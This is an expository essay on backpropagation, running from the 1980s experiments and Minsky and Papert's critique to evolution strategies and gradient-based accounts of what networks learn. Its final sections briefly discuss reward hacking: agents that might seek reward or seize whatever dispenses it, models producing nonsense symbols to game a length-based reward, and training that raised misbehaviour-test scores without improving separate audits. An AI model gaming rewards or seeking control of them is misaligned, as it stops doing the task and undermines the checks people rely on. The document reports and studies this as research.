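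The symmetry task was to decide whether a row of six binary inputs reads the same in both directions. In the 1986 version, a network with two hidden units learned the task in 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible inputs, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. For each hidden unit, the weights from two mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical pattern canceled out. Negative biases then kept both hidden units off, and the output unit came on.

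The inputs from the two sides must not cancel when the pattern is asymmetrical. The three weights on each side were about 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 in size, a ratio of 1:2:4, as in binary numbers. Each of the eight possible patterns on one side therefore gave a different sum, which only its mirror image on the other side could cancel. The second hidden unit had the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical pattern turned on one of the two units, which turned the output off. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of this solution and considered it much more elegant than their own.

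In all three tasks the training examples included every possible input, so the runs did not test the networks on new cases. They do show that gradient descent can find weights for tasks that are impossible without hidden units.

### What the hidden units came to encode

Hinton's first test was the 8-3-8 encoder, a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. Exactly one input is on at a time, and the network must turn on the matching output using only the information that passes through the hidden units. Three binary units have eight states, so Hinton expected to find the eight binary codes, as in a Boltzmann machine. The weights did not look right, and he concluded that backpropagation was not much good. Then he looked at the error and found that it was zero, because the network had used intermediate values. In the run published in 1985, four of the eight codes included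 a hidden unit at about 0.5.

Rumelhart and colleagues used the family trees experiment to test whether hidden units could learn structure absent from the input. They drew two family trees with the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. The trees yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The network received a person and a relationship and had to turn on the unit for the right relative, or both units if there were two. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input didn't show Colin's nationality or generation. These 24 units fed six hidden units, and another six hidden units encoded the 12 relationships. Two more hidden layers, of 12 and six units, led to the 24 outputs.

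After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts, the network also gave correct answers for the four it had not trained on. One of the six hidden units that encoded people distinguished the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the corresponding Italian had similar codes, and what the network learned about one tree carried over to the other. The error signals had pushed the units towards these features because those features helped the network predict relatives.

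The test used only four new facts, and the identical shape of the two trees was unusually favourable to generalization. A test from the previous year gave a similar result. It used a network with loops, which Rumelhart and colleagues handled by treating each time step as another layer with the same weights. The first two letters of each sequence determined the four digits that followed. After 260 sweeps through 20 sequences, the network completed four of five new ones correctly. It completed all five when the researchers retrained it from different random weights.

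According to the 1985 report, individual hidden units usually had no readable role, and only the pattern across all of them mattered. This was especially common when the network had more hidden units than the task required. The same task could also produce different solutions in different runs. In an experiment on telling the letter T from the letter C in any position and orientation, every hidden unit had the same weights but covered a different 3-by-3 patch of the image. In some runs the units became detectors for the T's protruding stem or for bars. The most common solution measured compactness, with a T switching off 21 hidden units and a C only 20.

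### Local minima

Hinton's second objection was that gradient descent would get stuck. With hidden units, the error surface is no longer a simple bowl and may contain local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

*Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* gives an example small enough for its error surface to be mapped. One input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit form a chain, all biases are fixed at zero, and the output must copy the input. If both weights start in the negative region, they move towards a squared error of 0.25, the best possible without biases. If both start positive, the second weight settles at about 0.73 as a compromise between two conflicting requirements, and the error stays at about 0.45. The gradient at the starting point does not show which minimum has the lower error.

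The exclusive-or runs failed in this way twice in hundreds of attempts. Both times, the network had two hidden units and no direct connections, and it gave the correct output for two patterns and 0.5 for the other two, even after 6,587 presentations of each. A network adding two-bit numbers with the minimum of two hidden units got stuck about half the time. It first learned the lowest digit of the sum, which is an exclusive-or problem, and often used the wrong hidden unit for it. The other hidden unit then had no access to the carry, and the network gave 4 as the sum of 3 and 3. With one extra hidden unit, it always succeeded.

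Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that poor local minima are a problem only for networks with barely enough connections for the task. Extra connections add dimensions to the space of weights, and these provide paths around the barriers. This explanation fits the addition results well, but they generalised from small experiments and did not prove it. In their 1985 report, they went further and called the problem "irrelevant in a wide variety of learning tasks".

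### NETtalk

NETtalk, the first larger network to attract wide attention, learned to read aloud and appeared on prime-time television. Sejnowski and Rosenberg built it and described it in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. The input was a window of seven letters. The output was the sound of the middle letter, described by features such as voicing and tongue position, along with stress. A commercial speech synthesiser turned the output into speech.

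They first trained it on 1,024 words of a child's recorded conversation. Early on, the network produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling. After ten passes the speech was understandable, and after 50 it got 95% of the sounds right. Without further training, it got 78% right on the next 439 words from the same child.

Critics had warned that a network with so many weights would just memorise its examples. The score on new words is evidence against this, and so is the network's limited storage capacity. Randomly changing every weight by up to 0.5 had little effect on its performance, so about four bits per weight would be precise enough. The whole network would then take up roughly 80,000 bits, compared with nearly 2,000,000 for the 20,012-word dictionary that Sejnowski and Rosenberg used in other runs. A somewhat larger network reached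 90% on that dictionary after five passes, which it could not have done by storing the words one by one.

The hidden layer helped, but less than the high reported scores suggest. On the 1,000 most common English words, a network with no hidden units scored 82%, and one with 120 hidden units scored 98%.

Few of NETtalk's hidden units had a clear individual role. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg grouped letter-to-sound pairs by the average hidden activity they produced, vowels separated completely from consonants. Three networks trained from different random starting weights ended up with completely different weights but nearly the same grouping. This is less striking than the family trees result, because the features that described the target sounds already distinguished vowels from consonants. It does show that the useful unit of analysis may be a pattern across many hidden units, since such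 a pattern can recur in networks with different weights.

NETtalk also relearned much faster after damage than it had originally learned. Hinton had looked for a similar effect in an early backpropagation network, failed to find it, and taken this as one more reason to lose interest.

### Brains

Hinton's students objected that neurons do not exchange real numbers. Backpropagation could still train networks, but the objection counted against it as a model of biology. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams conceded in their 1986 paper that the procedure "in its current form, is not a plausible model of learning in brains". They had already described a difficulty with loops in their 1985 report. Each unit would have to record its past activity for use in the backward pass, and it was unclear how a brain could do that. They hoped that their results would encourage a search for more plausible forms of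 gradient descent, which later researchers took up. Sejnowski and Rosenberg were similarly careful about NETtalk, noting that children learn to talk before they learn to read, while the network had to do everything in one stage.

### Minsky and Papert reply

In 1985 Rumelhart and colleagues declared that they had answered the challenge in *Perceptrons* and that its pessimism about multilayer machines was misplaced. Minsky and Papert disagreed in an epilogue to the 1988 edition. They wrote that backpropagation was "merely a particular way to compute a gradient" and that many of its enthusiasts wrongly believed it escaped the basic limits of hill-climbing. They also argued that success on small problems did not show that the method would scale to large ones. They suspected that smoothing the thresholds was wasteful, and suggested looking instead at how much each weight must change to push a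 unit's total input across its threshold. Widrow's group had tried a similar approach in the 1960s but had not found a general rule.

The symmetry network shows why the worry about scale was reasonable. Its weights double from one position to the next, so the same solution for a row of 40 inputs would need some weights about half a million times as large as others. The experiments of 1985 and 1986 did not rule out similar trouble on practical tasks.

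Later practice went against Minsky and Papert on the main question, whether the method would scale. Engineers have used the same backward calculation to train networks with many billions of weights on speech, images and text, and larger networks have generally done better. They learned this from experience, without the theory of which problems scale that Minsky and Papert had asked for.

In the 2011 interview *The problem with perceptrons*, Minsky still called it a "false rumor" that a different training method had overcome the limits he and Papert had proved, and said that a machine needs internal loops to count. The theorems still hold, because they concern what a network can represent, which no training method can change. But the 1985 parity network counted its four inputs without loops, because every hidden unit received all four. A fifth input would have required a new network.

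## How gradients became the usual explanation of what networks learn, 1986 to 2026

Backpropagation had many rivals in 1986, when Anderson tested eleven rules for training hidden units on a single task. The network received four data bits and a two-bit address, and had to output the data bit specified by the address. It had four hidden units and one output unit, which also received the inputs directly. Without hidden units, it can learn the right answer for only 40 of the 64 possible inputs.

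Each rule had 30 runs of 300,000 examples. These are the averages for seven of the eleven:

| Rule for the hidden units | Inputs still wrong at the end, out of 64 | Total errors during training |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, using only the signs of outgoing weights | 0.0 | 1,354 |
| Backpropagation | 0.0 | 1,962 |
| Reward-penalty with penalty prediction | 0.1 | 7,411 |
| Reward-penalty | 0.0 | 15,725 |
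| Polytope search | 14.2 | 94,977 |
| Random search near the best weights so far | 13.1 | 103,866 |
| Rosenblatt's procedure | 23.9 | 121,115 |

The two search methods hold the hidden weights fixed for a while, count the errors and then try other weights. In the reward-penalty rule, hidden units switch on and off partly at random, and all of them receive the same signal, which shows whether the network's answer was right or wrong. After a right answer, each unit becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. Penalty prediction uses units with little influence to detect inputs that the network gets wrong.

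Reward-penalty also solved the task, but backpropagation learned faster, making about an eighth as many errors along the way. Anderson warned that one task could not show how the rules would rank on harder ones. He also chose each rule's settings by trial and did not count that effort. Rosenblatt's procedure may have been at the greatest disadvantage, because Anderson never varied its three probabilities. But with only four hidden units to train, the comparison was fairly favorable to rules that rely on a single shared signal.

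### Why one score is a poor guide to many weights

*Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) compares learning from a shared score to each person in the United States judging their day's work by the gross national product. Everyone else's work also affects the figure, so one person's contribution can't be picked out.

The same thing happens when a program adds a random amount to every weight at once and looks at how the score changes. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the score with respect to weight i. The program adds σεᵢ to that weight, where σ is a small step size and εᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. With N weights, the score changes by about

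σ(g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + g_Nε_N)

To estimate gᵢ, the program multiplies this change by εᵢ and divides by σ, which gives

gᵢεᵢ² + εᵢ × (the sum of gⱼεⱼ over all the other weights)

The first term averages to gᵢ, as it should. The second averages to zero, but on a single trial it is typically √(N − 1) times as big as gᵢ if all the derivatives are about the same size. Averaging over P trials divides this noise by √P, so the program needs about N trials to make the noise as small as the signal. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives the variance factor for a matrix with m rows and n columns as mn + 1, the number of weights plus one.

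Random perturbation is therefore no better than nudging the weights one by one, while backpropagation takes about as much computation as three runs of the network. Hinton did see one advantage in learning from a score, since it also works on systems too complicated to differentiate.

Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, wrote that the main drawback of backpropagation is that learning time grows with the size of the task and the network. But random perturbation has the same problem and is also noisy.

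### Random feedback weights

The biological objection to backpropagation took longer to address. Synapses carry signals one way, so a brain using backpropagation would need a second set of connections running backward, with strengths that exactly matched the first. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) replaced the matching backward weights with fixed random ones, and the networks still learned.

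This can work even though a random backward weight will often have the wrong sign, because the forward weights adapt. Suppose the backward weight to a hidden unit is positive. Whenever the output is too low, the rule makes that unit more active. The forward weight changes in proportion to the output error times the unit's activity. Because the error and the activity now tend to rise together, the forward weight drifts towards positive as well. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* describes the result as an approximate backpropagation. According to *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, the weight updates can match those of backpropagation after a few passes through the data.

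The approximation gets worse as networks get deeper. A team that included Lillicrap and Hinton tested several brain-inspired learning rules on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) reports that all of them did far worse than backpropagation, although they had handled smaller image sets. The team noted that engineers had spent years tuning network designs for backpropagation, which may explain part of the gap.

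A reply the same year, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018), reported better results with standard image networks. Random feedback learned something on ImageNet, with ordinary backpropagation in the last layer. Sign-symmetry, in which the backward weights share the signs of the forward weights but not their sizes, did much better and came close to backpropagation. Anderson had similarly found that using only the signs of the outgoing weights did no harm on the multiplexer task.

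These rules drop the exact backward weights but keep nearly everything else in backpropagation. They compare outputs with targets, send an error signal back through the layers and give each hidden unit its own share of the credit. They are evidence that this credit can be approximate, at least in size, but not that a large network can learn without it.

### Evolution strategies

A stronger challenge came from the method that the noise argument seemed to rule out. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with up to eight billion weights without any backward pass. Their program makes 30 copies of the model, adds small random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies' answers. It then moves the original weights towards the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in the others:

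change in weights = (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Here N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, α is the step size, and Zᵢ is copy i's score relative to the average, in standard deviations.

Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The usual method for such training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question, compares their rewards and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. A seven-billion-weight model that began at 31.2% accuracy reached 66.8% with evolution strategies and at most 54.2% with GRPO. Evolution strategies scored higher on all seven models, even though they had tuned the settings of the gradient methods separately for each one.

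Later comparisons found smaller differences. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies on school mathematics problems of 72.07% for plain evolution strategies, 73.26% for GRPO and 73.53% for its improved version of evolution strategies. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found evolution strategies ahead by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points on four tasks.

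Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that for much of training, all 30 noisy copies did worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. In a space with billions of dimensions, random steps all have almost the same length, so the noise damages every copy by a similar amount. The differences between their scores still indicate which directions are better. Averaging the copies then shrinks the useless part of the movement and leaves the useful part intact, which is how 30 trials can be enough for billions of weights.

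It does not shrink it very far. By their calculation, for every unit of distance that a seven-billion-weight model moves in the useful direction, it moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. The noise is as bad as the argument predicts. It just does little harm, because a language model tolerates large random changes to its weights. In their model, the noise reduces the expected improvement by

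(α²/2N) × (the total curvature of the reward surface)

Flat directions add nothing to this penalty, however many there are. Once N is large enough to make the penalty small, extra copies hardly help. In the experiments, this happened at an N of around 30.

Hinton's point about credit still holds. Evolution strategies give an extremely noisy estimate of any single weight's contribution, but the model still improves. The stray movement of the weights may do some harm. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn and found that evolution strategies moved its weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, in a nearly perpendicular direction. After training with evolution strategies, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while after GRPO it rose to 78.3%. But evolution strategies did better on a test of following instructions.

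The language models in all these comparisons had already learned language through backpropagation. Starting from random weights with evolution strategies takes much more computation. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 noisy copies per update. It predicted text slightly better than a network trained with backpropagation, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, but took about 180 times as many GPU hours to train. The two networks had different designs, so this is not a clean comparison of training methods. Dailey and colleagues trained an image classifier from random weights with only 16 copies, but it had only 60,000 weights. For now, evolution strategies can replace the backward pass in the last stage of training a language model, but they rely on backpropagation for the earlier training,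 which takes most of the computation.

### From training method to explanation

Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to both the sending unit's output and the receiving unit's error signal, so training gradually builds up the pathways that were active when they could help reduce the error. Many researchers therefore explain a trained network's behaviour by the gradients that shaped it. They argue that the network performs certain computations because such computations lowered the error in situations that arose during training.

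Reinforcement learning adds one factor. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the program samples an action, receives a reward and applies

change in w = η × reward × (derivative of the log probability of that action with respect to w)

The reward multiplies the size of the step. It need not be among the network's inputs, and the formula does not require the network to represent it.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, built an influential argument on this fact in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward shapes an agent's computations, but that those computations may be about something other than reward. Many people working on AI risk had assumed that a sufficiently capable agent trained on reward would come to want reward itself, and would seize control of whatever dispensed it.

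Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later works out that it could press the button itself. Doing so would make it press the button more often in future, but a robot whose decisions depend on rubbish has no reason to want that. Turner did not rule out that an agent could come to value reward, but argued that this would take a particular training history and should not be the default assumption.

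For alignment, this means the designer of a reward function has to think more about which computations it will strengthen during training and less about whether it expresses exactly what people want.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised the main objection in a comment on the essay. If a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to outscore a policy of trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Turner's argument provides a partial answer, since training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, and a robot that never tries the button never gets rewarded for pressing it. How much this helps depends on how often doing the task and getting the reward require different actions during training. With capable models and flawed reward functions, that may be quite often.

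The writer Gwern Branwen objected that the essay describes only some kinds of reinforcement learning. Reward is the target by design in systems such as DeepMind's MuZero, which learn to predict reward and then search for the actions with the highest predicted total.

In November 2022, Turner also withdrew the essay's original claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because it is not true in general. One reason for caution is that the update rule requires the sending unit to be active but not the receiving one. Training can therefore strengthen a hidden unit that contributed nothing to an answer but would have helped if active. "Training strengthens what was active and helped" is a convenient shorthand, but not quite accurate.

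Qiu and colleagues report a case that shows how hard it is to settle the dispute from behaviour. They rewarded models based only on how close their answers were in length to the shortest correct one. Training strengthened whatever produced the right length, and some of the models trained with GRPO began to produce short strings of nonsensical symbols. Turner and Christiano would both expect this result, and the output does not show whether a model had learned a habit of emitting symbols or was working out what would score well.

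### Controlling where a capability is stored

If gradients determine which parts of a network acquire a capability, blocking some gradients should change where the capability ends up. Alex Cloud, Turner and colleagues tested this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They labeled some of the training examples and let only a chosen part of the network learn from them.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from them. During training, gradients from images of 0 to 4 flowed back through only one half of these numbers, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 through only the other half. A new decoder trained on the second half alone could rebuild the digits 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4. They also steered a language model's learning about one topic into a set of extra units. When they deleted those units, the model lost much of its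 ability on that topic.

Igor Shilov and colleagues developed the method further in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia and confined what it learned about biology to weights that they could remove. After they removed those weights, restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

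These experiments are better evidence for the gradient account than any argument from the formula, because the researchers intervened on the gradients and this changed where the capability was located. But they support only a claim about location. The designer chose the topic and supplied the labels, and the experiments don't show how the weights the capability is confined to produce it.

### Same output, different internals

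Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by picking their favourites from sets of random variations. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train the other, which had the same design, to reproduce the finished image.

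The networks produced nearly identical pictures but differed internally. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close one eye without changing the rest of the face. In its gradient-trained counterpart, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways unrelated to its parts.

A low error therefore does not determine how a network is organised inside, which also depends on how the network reached that error. The comparison uses tiny networks and changes both the search method and the history, so it does not establish that gradients caused the disorder. Picbreeder's visitors were not aiming at a skull, and their networks produced many simpler images along the way, whereas gradient descent had the finished image as its target from the start.

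### What a gradient leaves out

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. When training has settled, the gradient is close to zero for every weight, including those whose removal would ruin the network. Plaut and Hinton got around this by shrinking every weight slightly at each update. A weight then kept its size only if the gradient continually counteracted the shrinkage, so its final size indicated how much the task depended on it.

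Assigning credit by gradients doesn't show what a network will do on new inputs. Suppose one hidden unit detects the shape of a cow and another detects grass, and in the training pictures both are on for every cow and off for everything else. Their connections to the output unit then receive the same gradient on every example. If the output is a simple weighted sum and both weights start at zero, each ends at 0.5. The training error is zero, but a cow on a beach scores 0.5 instead of 1 because only the shape detector is on.

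In 1987, Plaut and Hinton trained a network to tell rising tones from level ones in noisy synthetic recordings. With a fixed set of 1,000 examples, the network learned to use accidental patterns in the noise and did badly on new recordings. The gradients had adjusted the weights to use those patterns, just as they would have for real features of the signal. When Plaut and Hinton instead generated fresh noise for every example, the network got 97.8% right.

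Fresh noise is easy to generate for artificial tones, but it is harder to know what to vary when the aim is good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's language model Claude on cases much like those in a test of misbehaviour. Scores on that test improved, but the models did no better on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas was less like the test, but it cut misbehaviour there to about zero. Both kinds of training used gradient descent, and finding out what each had taught required tests outside the training data.
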